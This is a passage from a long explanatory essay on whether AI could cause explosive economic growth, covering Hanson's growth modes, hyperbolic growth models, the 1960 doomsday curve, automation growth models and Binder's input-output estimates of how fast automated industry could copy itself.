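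The proposed cause, machine intelligence, doesn't by itself lead to a doubling time of weeks. In a comment on Hanson's post *Testing My Growth Model*, a reader quotes the result of Hanson's separate mathematical model of machine intelligence, in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, so output doubles every 18 months. This would be explosive growth by Davidson's definition, but it is at least thirty times slower than the extrapolation from past jumps in growth, which is the source of Hanson's shortest figures.

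### What Hanson thinks now

Hanson's later statements mostly describe doublings in months. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he writes that once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker, the economy could double "every few months or even faster". He no longer relies only on the old ratios. He also argues that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, so if factories could make everything they need, including their workers, the whole economy could double in about that time. It can't at present because the number of human workers takes decades to double. Elsewhere on his blog, he has kept to the older figure of a few weeks or less.

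Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* is about emulations, now favors them less than he did. He thinks they are only slightly more likely than systems built on language models to reach human level first. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that AI in general is the most likely cause of the next jump in growth, and that another jump, to an even faster mode, could plausibly follow within a year or two.

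Hanson has been far more cautious about timing than most people who expect explosive growth. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put human-level AI at least a century away. Later, when the language model GPT-3 was in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150 and offered to bet that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within thirty years. He had left graduate school for AI research in 1983 because impressive demonstrations had convinced him that success was near, and he had seen similar demonstrations every decade since. He preferred to judge progress by AI's share of world income, which was then tiny and rising slowly. AI has advanced greatly since then, which weakens the case for his date, but his forecast of how fast the economy would grow after human-level AI arrives doesn't depend on that date.

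More recently, he has worried that growth may stop first. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years because of falling birth rates. Fewer people would mean a smaller economy and less innovation, possibly for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives in time to make up for the smaller workforce.

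## Has growth been accelerating throughout history?

Hanson describes history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. Other researchers think growth has been speeding up the whole time, because the world economy grows faster the larger it gets. This is the hyperbolic growth hypothesis. If it is right, the agricultural and industrial revolutions were parts of one long acceleration, and the steady growth of the richest countries since about 1870 may be only a pause in it.

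### Why the curve reaches infinity

The hypothesis comes down to one equation:

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is the size of the economy (or the population), s is a constant that sets the pace, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is one, an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy gets larger.

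Any B above zero leads to infinite output at a finite date. The easiest way to see this is to follow the quantity 1/Y^B, which shrinks as the economy grows:

yearly change in 1/Y^B = −B × (growth rate) × (1/Y^B) = −B × s × Y^B × (1/Y^B) = −sB

The powers of Y cancel, so 1/Y^B falls by the same amount every year and must eventually reach zero, which can only happen if Y is infinite. The time left until then is 1 / (B × the current growth rate).

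| B | Rise in output that doubles the growth rate | Time to infinite output, starting from 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 33 years |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 61 years |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 333 years |
| 0 | none is enough | never |

### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of why growth would speed up. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. If one farmer works out a better way to store grain, every other farmer can copy it without the first losing anything. A population twice as large should come up with about twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

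For most of history, better ideas led to more people. Most families lived close to subsistence, so when a new method raised harvests, more of their children survived. The population grew until each person had about as much food as before. The larger population then had more ideas, which led to more food and more people again.

The wage model that Bouscasse and colleagues applied to England, in which α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages, shows how this produces the hyperbolic equation. If wages always return to subsistence, the population must grow whenever productivity does:

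growth of population = (growth of productivity) / α

If α is one half, a 1 percent improvement in farming eventually supports about 2 percent more people. Kremer also assumes that productivity's growth rate is proportional to the number of people who might have ideas, so it equals c × L, where L is the population and c is a constant. The population then grows at a rate of (c/α) × L, which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to one. When Kremer fitted a similar equation to a million years of population estimates, two versions gave B values of 1.03 and 1.22, according to Roodman.

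Kremer also tested the mechanism without relying on growth rates. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people means more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reached the others. Around 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by population density as by area. Eurasia and Africa came first, and Flinders Island came last because its inhabitants had died out. But there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in domesticable plants and animals.

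### The doomsday curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied the same equation to world population in *Doomsday* (1960), three decades before Kremer. They argued that, unlike other species, humans communicate and form coalitions to solve problems, so crowding might help them multiply. They used 24 population estimates from the past 2,000 years, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The best fit had a B of about one and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

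Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, but the mathematics was serious. When demographers called the work "ridiculous" in letters to *Science*, von Foerster and the students defended it, and textbooks cited the equation into the 1980s.

In rounded form, the curve is 180 billion people divided by the number of years left until doomsday.

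| Date | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.09 | about 0.2 |
| 1960 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 53 | 8.1 |
| 12 November 2026 | 66,000 | 8.3 |

The curve implied that each person would have about two square metres of land on the day before doomsday. But for more than thirty years, it underestimated the population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, there were still more people than the equation predicted.

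The trend had already broken by then. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, as Roodman notes, and has since fallen by half. The curve implied growth of 3 percent a year by 1993, but the actual rate was about 1.5 percent. The population had been so far above the curve that it took 25 years of slowing growth to fall below it.

The cause was the demographic transition, in which a country moves from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, as better medicine, sanitation and food supplies keep more children alive. The population then grows quickly, though women have no more babies than before. After some decades, parents start to have fewer children, and population growth slows. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

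ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) lists family planning, women's education, contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and better child survival as reasons for the fall. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to have the family size they want. Some economists add that modern technology raises the value of education, so parents prefer fewer children and spend more on each. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

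Von Foerster and the students recommended halving the birth rate to prevent the disaster. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly because of choices families made for their own reasons.

Kremer's feedback loop is now broken. Larger populations may still have more ideas, and more ideas still raise output, but people in richer countries use the extra output to live better rather than to have more children. Anyone who projects the old acceleration forward has to explain what would replace population growth in the loop.

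### Roodman's model of world output

Growth in world output has not slowed as much as population growth, because output per person has kept rising. Roodman therefore fitted the equation to gross world product, which he considers a better measure of humanity's capacity to innovate. His technical paper, which he posted on the preprint site arXiv in 2026, is dated June 2020 and its data end in 2019.

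His preferred series has 36 observations. It starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He added two terms to the equation, roughly as follows:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Here δ is a constant for gains and losses that don't depend on the size of the economy, such as tools wearing out. The shocks stand for events like plagues and wars. They occur at every moment and have lasting effects, since an economy that shrinks in a plague also grows more slowly afterwards. In the simulated histories, small differences in luck add up, so that one economy explodes by 3000 BCE while others still haven't by 5000 CE.

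The best fit has a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That estimate is far enough above zero to rule out exponential growth if the data and the form of the model are right. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. When Roodman ran the simulations forward from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never would was about 1 in 10^69.

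He had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output only a possibility, but it barely helped. He still doesn't believe the forecast. A model that predicts infinity has usually left out something that becomes important as the numbers get large. To show what might be missing, he added a stock of natural resources that renews itself slowly and shrinks as the economy uses it. In this version, output takes off as before, but the boom destroys the resources and output collapses to almost nothing.

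Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. An economy whose growth depends on its own size tends to move away from any steady path, either up or down. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another large rise, but also lists it with pandemics and nuclear war as a possible cause of collapse.

The model also has problems in the period with the best data. Roodman fitted it to the years before 1820 and found that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's projections. In the same kind of test, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile. All four observations since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so this pattern suggests that growth departed from its earlier course in the nineteenth century and has done so again recently.

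The forecast date has also moved later. With data only up to 2000, the same method gives a median year of 2031, and adding data through 2019 moves it to 2047. A curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

Roodman's model does worst on income per person, whose growth now accounts for most economic growth in rich countries. When he fitted the model to a long series of income per person in France, as a stand-in for the technological frontier, the median simulated history exploded before 6600 BCE.

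### How much of the early data is guesswork?

All these fits depend on figures for periods when nobody counted the world's people. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel reviewed the sources and found very little support for the hyperbolic hypothesis. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

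Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that book, were open about their methods. Roodman quotes them as saying "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." HYDE, a database of historical population, lists margins of error of 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for AD 1 and 25 percent for 1700. Different books often give similar numbers, but mainly because their authors copied or adjusted one another's.

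Population estimates for earlier periods are less reliable. Roodman checked a 1984 calculation that gives a population of half a million for the period from 1,000,000 to 500,000 BCE. It assumes 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres. That would be 9.7 million people, so either the density or the total must be wrong. Hanson's series includes the half-million figure.

Estimates of early output require further assumptions. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no independent figures for income, so he assumed that it rose and fell with population. In his series, world income per person therefore drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, though historians think that the survivors in Europe became richer. De Long's method, which Hanson's series relies on, implies that income rose between AD 1 and 1000, but the economic historian Angus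 Maddison later estimated that it fell.

Roodman tested whether such errors matter by raising or lowering all the early figures together, and the median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. Modern data largely determine that date, so the test is weaker evidence about whether growth was already speeding up before modern times. When he included three guesses from before 10,000 BCE, the model's probability, judged from its starting point, that the economy would never take off rose from almost zero to 98 percent.

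Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, shows how much the evidence for early acceleration depends on the population estimate for AD 1. Suppose the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates for that period give about fortyfold, so growth must have sped up before 1700. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, which is close enough to fortyfold, given the errors in the data, to be compatible with no acceleration.

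### One long acceleration or a single break?

Garfinkel argues that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700, the range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. He also looked at archaeological estimates that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to population. In several regions, these show a burst of growth around the time intensive farming began, and no steady acceleration afterwards.

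He finds a break plausible because farming and industrial economies differ in many ways. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, moved goods no faster than a horse or a sailing ship, and had almost no organised research. They also grew partly by clearing land and spreading existing crops, and this growth may be wrongly counted as the result of new ideas in Kremer's model. Countries with similar populations grow at very different rates today, so something other than population size must be able to keep growth slow for a long time and then allow it to speed up.

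The economic historian Robert Allen tells one such story. Trade made English wages unusually high, and England had cheap coal, so English employers could profit from labour-saving, fuel-burning machines that would have lost money elsewhere. Once people had improved the machines, they became worth using in other countries too. In this account, the speed-up depended on an unusual combination of prices in one place and had little to do with the size of the world economy.

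Roodman replies that Garfinkel used the wrong test. Garfinkel defined the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of one. But a B of 0.55 or even 0.1 also leads to infinity, so the test should be whether B is above zero. Garfinkel's range for B gives little support to either side, because it includes zero and nearly every value up to Roodman's estimate.

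Roodman also thinks Kremer's equation has an advantage over a sum of separate growth modes because it follows from a theory. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, past and future, were already present two million years ago.

Christiano defends continuous acceleration in two ways. First, he argues that a model with three separate growth rates and two dates of change is less likely before anyone looks at the data, because it has more numbers to adjust than a single curve. Those extra numbers help it fit almost any history better, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Second, he simulated continuously accelerating growth with random shocks, and the results often looked like two unrelated curves joined together. A historian who saw one of these results would probably conclude that a revolution had occurred and attribute it to some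 cause.

Christiano accepts that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. He says that without them people should return to their prior view, and that the more reliable figures since 1500 show growth that keeps speeding up. Garfinkel answers that growth would also speed up over several centuries during a one-off transition, especially one that spread from country to country. He considers the two accounts about equally plausible. Even the figures since 1500 are uncertain, since estimates made in the 1970s of China's population at the time still differed by as much as 15 percent. The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* leans slightly towards acceleration and calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

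### The modern curve starts around 1700

Yakovenko, a physicist, repeated von Foerster's exercise with population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took nearly 3,000 years to triple. Growth then accelerated slowly, following a curve whose growth rate is the sum of a constant and a term that rises with population. That curve would not reach infinity until 3130 and implies a population of only 0.8 billion today.

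From around 1700 to about 2000, the population followed a curve about four times as steep as the previous one, which would reach infinity in 2030. It then fell below that curve.

This makes it hard to accept a popular version of the hyperbolic story, Slate Star Codex's *1960*, which argues that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome with modern methods could have plotted the shrinking doubling times and predicted infinite growth for around the early twenty-first century. By Yakovenko's fit, someone who extended the trend in 1700 would have been wrong by 1,100 years. But he also finds some acceleration before 1700, so his results don't fully support Garfinkel either.

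Yakovenko relies on HYDE for the years before 1800, and Roodman warns that HYDE mostly fills the gaps between older estimates with evenly spaced values. The smooth exponential growth before 3000 BCE may partly result from this gap-filling. The break around 1700 is better supported, because the population has grown about thirteenfold since then, far more than any plausible error in the estimates.

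Yakovenko's explanation for the break is less convincing. He attributes it to fossil fuels, since carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But more people burn more fuel, so the two would rise together even if population growth caused the emissions. Coal also came too late. Crafts estimates that steam power added almost nothing to British productivity before 1830, and most of the world used little coal until well into the nineteenth century. Food crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, are a better candidate for the early part of the rise.

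Yakovenko also forecasts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. By the UN's count, it has already passed that number and is still growing by about 70 million a year.

### What past acceleration says about another one

Both sides of this debate agree that world growth has sped up enormously in the past few centuries. Christiano sums up the historical evidence for another acceleration as "maybe, maybe not". He thinks even this uncertainty is a big departure from the usual assumption that the future will be like the recent past, but he relies on current developments in technology to judge whether growth will accelerate again.

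History is a much worse guide to when growth would explode. If we keep Roodman's B of 0.55 but start from today's growth of about 3 percent, the projected date of infinite output moves from 2047 to the late 2080s, and growth doesn't reach 30 percent a year until around 2080. Someone who fully accepts the hyperbolic hypothesis could therefore still expect fairly ordinary growth for the next decade or two.

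The hypothesis also provides poor support for doublings in weeks, because they occur only at the end of the curve. With a B of 0.55, output doubles in two weeks only when about six weeks remain before the curve reaches infinity. A smooth acceleration, unlike Hanson's jumps between steady modes, gives no reason to expect growth to settle at that speed.

The best reason to take the past acceleration seriously is the mechanism behind it. For thousands of years, extra output probably led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The demographic transition broke the link between output and population, which may be why growth in the leading economies stopped speeding up even as the world's population multiplied. If machines could do people's work, including research, extra output could be used to build more machines, and the feedback loop might start again.

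## Why do growth models explode when machines replace all labour?

Growth models show the conditions under which machines could restart the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. If machines replace all labour, an economy can keep growing just by building more machines. If machines also do the research, growth can speed up without limit. In both cases, the initial pace of growth depends mainly on how long a machine takes to produce output worth as much as the machine itself.

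### Why more machines aren't enough today

In the standard model, people reinvest part of output in capital. More capital raises output, which leaves more to reinvest. This loop weakens because the number of workers is limited. In Davidson's example, extra laptops make people more productive at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

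Suppose a country saves 20 percent of its output, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. This is close to the American case. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion, about 2.5 years of output at the time. The country's capital then grows by 0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05 = 3 percent a year. If each 1 percent of extra capital adds a third of a percent to output, output grows by only 1 percent a year.

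Capital therefore grows faster than output, and replacing worn-out equipment takes up a growing share of the country's saving. When the capital stock equals four years of output, replacement takes up all of the saving, and growth stops. By then the capital stock has doubled, but output has risen by only 26 percent. In this model, lasting growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

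### An economy that runs on machines alone

Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do, including building and repairing other machines. An economy with twice as many machines can run two identical factories instead of one, so its output doubles. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = A × K

where Y is output per year, K is the value of all capital, including AI systems and robots, and A is the output that each dollar of capital yields in a year. If people reinvest a share s of output, and a share δ of capital wears out each year, then

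yearly change in K = s × Y − δ × K

Dividing both sides by K, and using the fact that Y / K equals A, gives

growth rate = s × A − δ

Nothing on the right-hand side shrinks as the economy gets larger, so growth never slows. But the growth rate may be ordinary. With the same figures as before, A is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4, and growth is 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3 percent a year, about the world economy's present pace.

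To grow faster, the economy must reinvest a larger share of its output or use capital that produces its own value sooner. The table shows the longest that capital could take to produce its own value at each growth rate. Because new machines start producing at once, growth compounds continuously, so doubling every year means a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, in the formula.

| Growth of output | Time for capital to produce its own value, if people reinvest 20% | The same, if people reinvest 50% |
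|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 30% a year | 8 months | 19 months |
| Doubling every year | 3 months | 8 months |
| Doubling every month | 9 days | 22 days |
| Doubling every two weeks | 4 days | 10 days |

Even if people reinvested half of everything they produced, the economy could double every two weeks only if capital produced its own value in ten days. Today's capital takes about ninety times as long. Full automation alone is therefore not enough to make the economy double in weeks. Factories, power stations, mines and computers would also have to become far cheaper relative to what they produce, which depends on how quickly real machinery can copy itself.

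### How much would an AI worker cost?

Full automation could make capital more productive if AI workers cost little compared with the value of their work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the effect with a model that holds technology constant. Labour accounts for 70 percent of production and capital for 30 percent, and people divide their savings between AI workers and ordinary capital.

One estimate of the cost of replacing human labour with AI starts from the assumption that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second. When the estimate was made, that much computing power cost about $15,000, including electricity. If AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and people saved 20 percent of output, the economy would grow by 30 percent a year without any new ideas.

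The result depends heavily on that cost. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 calculations a second, raises the cost of an AI worker to $150,000. The same formula then gives growth of about 6 percent a year, before depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current prices, though they expect the price of computing to keep halving about every two and a half years. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies, and an industrial robot for spot welding cost around $100,000.

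For output to double every two weeks in this model, an AI worker would have to cost only about $40. All the world's ordinary capital, such as buildings, roads and power stations, would also have to be worth little more than one day's output. This is possible in the model because cheap workers can make up for almost any shortage of equipment. Real workers can't do that, so the model is a poor guide to growth at such speeds.

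### When machines also do the research

The argument so far assumes that technology does not improve. If machines also do research, each new machine can add to output and help make the others more productive. Any number of factories can use the same design, so doubling the machines doubles output even without new designs. Better designs then make output more than double, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

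The effect is weaker than it sounds, because ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that American research productivity halves every 13 years. The United States must therefore double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate. Trammell told Epoch AI that, on these figures, research inputs have to grow about three times as fast as productivity.

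Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with two equations. In the first, output depends on technology and capital:

Y = A × K^β

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when capital, including AI workers, rises by 1 percent. The second describes research:

growth rate of A = c × I^λ / A^φ

where I is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. A larger φ means that each advance makes the next one harder. In the long run, 1 percent more research effort raises technology by λ/φ percent. From the figures of Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu take this ratio to be 0.32.

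Growth accelerates if

β + λ/φ > 1

To see why, suppose that output doubles and people spend the same shares of it as before on capital and research. Both inputs eventually double too. Twice the research raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. What happens next depends on β:

| Case | β | Effect of twice the capital | Effect of capital and research together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 0.4 | 1.32 times the output | 1.65 times the output |
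| Break-even | 0.68 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| Machines do all the work | 1 | 2 times | 2.5 times |

Doubling capital and research in today's economy produces less than another doubling of output, so the feedback weakens with each round, whereas with full automation it produces more than another doubling and the feedback strengthens. Davidson gives the same answer to people who think explosive growth is impossible because new ideas keep getting harder to find. The models already include this difficulty, and research effort can keep up because the number of AI researchers grows with the economy.

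Taken literally, a growth model in which machines replace all labour implies infinite output at a finite date. AEI quotes Charles Jones as reaching the same conclusion from a model in which capital replaces all labour in producing both goods and ideas.

Growth that accelerates can still be slow for a long time. Suppose that research initially improves technology by 1 percent a year in the machine economy that already grows by 3 percent. If research effort then rises in line with output, and researchers never duplicate each other's work, the two equations give growth of about 5 percent after ten years, 7 percent after twenty, 13 percent after forty and 30 percent after about 55. Cheap AI workers would bring that last date much closer. In these models, growth accelerates only if there are increasing returns, and how soon it becomes fast depends largely on the cost of machines.

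The value of β is also uncertain. It would be one if people or machines could increase every physical input, but nobody can make more land. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the limits are still distant. People have built on only about 1.5 percent of the habitable land, and the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy in sunlight as the world uses. They think this leaves room for output to grow at least a hundredfold, even if efficiency doesn't improve. A hundredfold rise would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth a year, or three months if output doubled every two weeks.

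### What happens on the way to full automation?

These equations describe an economy that has already automated everything. Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to simulate how it gets there. In this model, spending on chips and AI research increases the supply of computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks. That raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing. Rapid investment also costs more in the model, because builders can't double the number of chip factories overnight at the usual price.

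A single imaginary planner makes every investment decision to give people the most valuable consumption over time. As AI takes over more tasks, labour gradually becomes something the planner can buy, and the economy approaches the machine-only model above. Technology outside AI stays constant, so AI research can't speed up progress in fields such as medicine or construction. In models of this kind, growth usually levels off after full automation. According to the technical paper, including this wider progress would often make growth hyperbolic, and the planner can't sensibly compare plans when future consumption has no limit.

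Even so, in the simulations in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do 50 to 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho then made the model more cautious by assuming that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors are unsure whether full automation is achievable, and that workers who lose their jobs never find other kinds of work. Under these assumptions, growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent at around full automation.

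The standard version of the model doesn't match the present well. In it, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth figure extremely unlikely and say they built the model for qualitative insight. They see the investment figure as some evidence that the world spends too little on AI. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that under full automation, so huge investments could be worthwhile if they made full automation happen sooner. But they can't fully explain the gap between the model's investment and actual investment, because the model still puts 15 percent of world output into AI when investors are cautious and companies capture less of the benefit.

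A simpler reading is that the planner knows too much. In the standard version, it knows in advance how much computing full automation will take, which no real investor knows. Trammell considers that amount the model's biggest uncertainty. Nobody can be confident that any particular amount would be enough to automate everything, and he thinks the assumed path from today's AI to that point "just seems totally made up". Ho, his interviewer, agreed that it was "pretty made up" but asked what else modellers could do. Trammell suggests waiting for data on which tasks AI has taken over and extrapolating from them. Until then, *GATE* is better evidence of what would follow from rapid automation than of how soon automation will come.

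### Do the models assume their own conclusion?

The Foundation for American Innovation calls explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of the models' assumptions. Growth eventually fades if β is slightly below one and technology stands still, but output goes to infinity if β is slightly above one. Nobody has measured β, so forecasts that depend on its exact value don't deserve much trust.

This is a good objection to forecasts of the distant future but a weaker one to forecasts of the next few decades. Suppose that β is 0.9 and technology doesn't improve, so returns diminish. If capital starts out growing by 30 percent a year, it would still be growing by about 12 percent a year after a thousandfold expansion, by which time the world would already have changed completely.

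The Foundation also expects the return on research to fall from 0.32 towards zero without a major breakthrough. It compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, who earn little because employers can always find more of them. The comparison works only if the number of workers grows while everything else stays fixed, but in these models capital grows too. Erdil and Besiroglu think disappointing research is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because their model reaches 30 percent growth even with constant technology. Their argument depends on how accurately they estimate the cost of an AI worker.

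Even with productive AI researchers, increasing returns in one industry may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. The Foundation imagines a pizzeria that gets better at making pizza the more it sells. Eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza are of limited use for making hamburgers. In some newer growth models, new firms and products spread research so thinly that growth stays steady. Davidson became slightly more inclined to expect steady growth after examining one of these models, by the economist Pietro Peretto. But the model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many real markets have become more concentrated. It also implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms.

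A related problem is who would consume the extra output. Copying every factory and every person doubles total output and leaves each person as well off as before. But if we copy only the factories, the same people must consume twice as much, and they may not want two of everything. Erdil and Besiroglu think this makes explosive growth considerably harder if AI can't speed up research into new and better products. But they point out that most people are far poorer than the richest people in their own country. Raising everyone to that standard would increase output many times over without any new technology.

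The research equation puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do at the same time. If λ is one half, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, starting immediately. Trammell thinks that can't be right, because engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, no matter how many there are. An economy that doubled every two weeks would need useful results from research within days, so it would run into this limit long before one that grew by 30 percent a year.

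Trammell adds that growth could also be faster than the equation predicts. Large research projects are slow partly because people share information poorly, and a single AI system with the knowledge of a whole laboratory might avoid much of that delay.

Even the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find has another explanation. Trammell mentions a paper in which James Bessen and a co-author argue that companies increasingly spend research money on taking business from one another. If an online retailer spends billions to beat a rival that would have served customers almost as well, research spending rises but productivity barely does. The figure of 0.32 would then partly measure how companies compete, and might be quite different in an economy run by machines.

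The economist Matt Clancy makes a more general criticism in *The Great Inflection?*, his debate with Besiroglu. Economists try to leave out of a model only what doesn't matter, but the further they apply it beyond the conditions it was built to explain, the more likely it is that something they left out has become important. AEI argues that explosive growth "breaks the models" because it requires businesses and consumers to adapt instantly and data centres to get permits without delay.

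Besiroglu replies that past accelerations and East Asia's catch-up growth justify judging the arguments on their merits without waiting for a perfect model. AEI's version of the criticism also goes too far, because infinite output would require instant adjustment but 30 percent growth would not. When Erdil and Besiroglu added delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them, predicted growth fell only slightly. But their test doesn't cover the delay from businesses that take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

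People who accept the equations still disagree about how likely explosive growth is. Clancy agrees that Besiroglu has described the models fairly, yet gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI able to do most human work would raise growth at least tenfold for a decade. Besiroglu gives 65 percent. Davidson's estimate, for AI that can replace workers in every task, is more than one in three. In 2021 he also doubted that growth would rise to 30 percent a year within the next twenty years, because he thought economic statistics should already show signs of such a rise if it were close, and they didn't.

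## How fast could automated industry copy itself?

Growth models don't determine how long machines take to produce output worth as much as themselves. If robots did all the work, output could double only once factories, mines and power stations had built a second set of themselves. Data on the inputs that real industries use suggest that this would take about a year with today's production methods, while estimates of weeks assume machines that nobody has built.

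### What industries need from one another

The most detailed estimate is in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The US government compiles them from business surveys, and the latest detailed set describes 2017. The entry for aluminium smelting shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast American steel needs in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

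Binder adds figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. To see how these give a growth rate, imagine an economy with a single good that serves as both material and machine. Each dollar of output then has three uses:

1 = a + d + g × k

Production uses up a fraction a of output as material, and a fraction d replaces worn-out machines. Making a dollar's worth of output a year takes machines worth k dollars, so growth at a rate g takes new machines worth g × k for each dollar of output. If all the remaining output goes into new machines, and a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and k is 0.8, then g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.5 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years.

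The real calculation has 398 such equations, one for each industry. They must all hold at the same time, because machine builders can't expand for long without more steel. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. For the United States, with free labour and no consumption, that rate is 0.61 a year, which doubles output in 1.1 years. Binder finds similar rates for other rich countries.

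This is far faster than today's growth partly because Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and in the calculation they consume nothing. If it reinvested everything, an economy whose capital is worth 2.5 years of output would grow by about 35 percent a year and double in two years. Much of the remaining difference comes from the mix of industries. Houses, shops and hospitals make up a large part of American capital, and they don't help to build factories. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to about 20 percent.

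Binder then adds the costs that the first figure leaves out, one at a time:

| Costs included | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Building delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

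The cost of robots makes little difference because it would be small compared with the value of their work. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock would do about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would still double in about two years.

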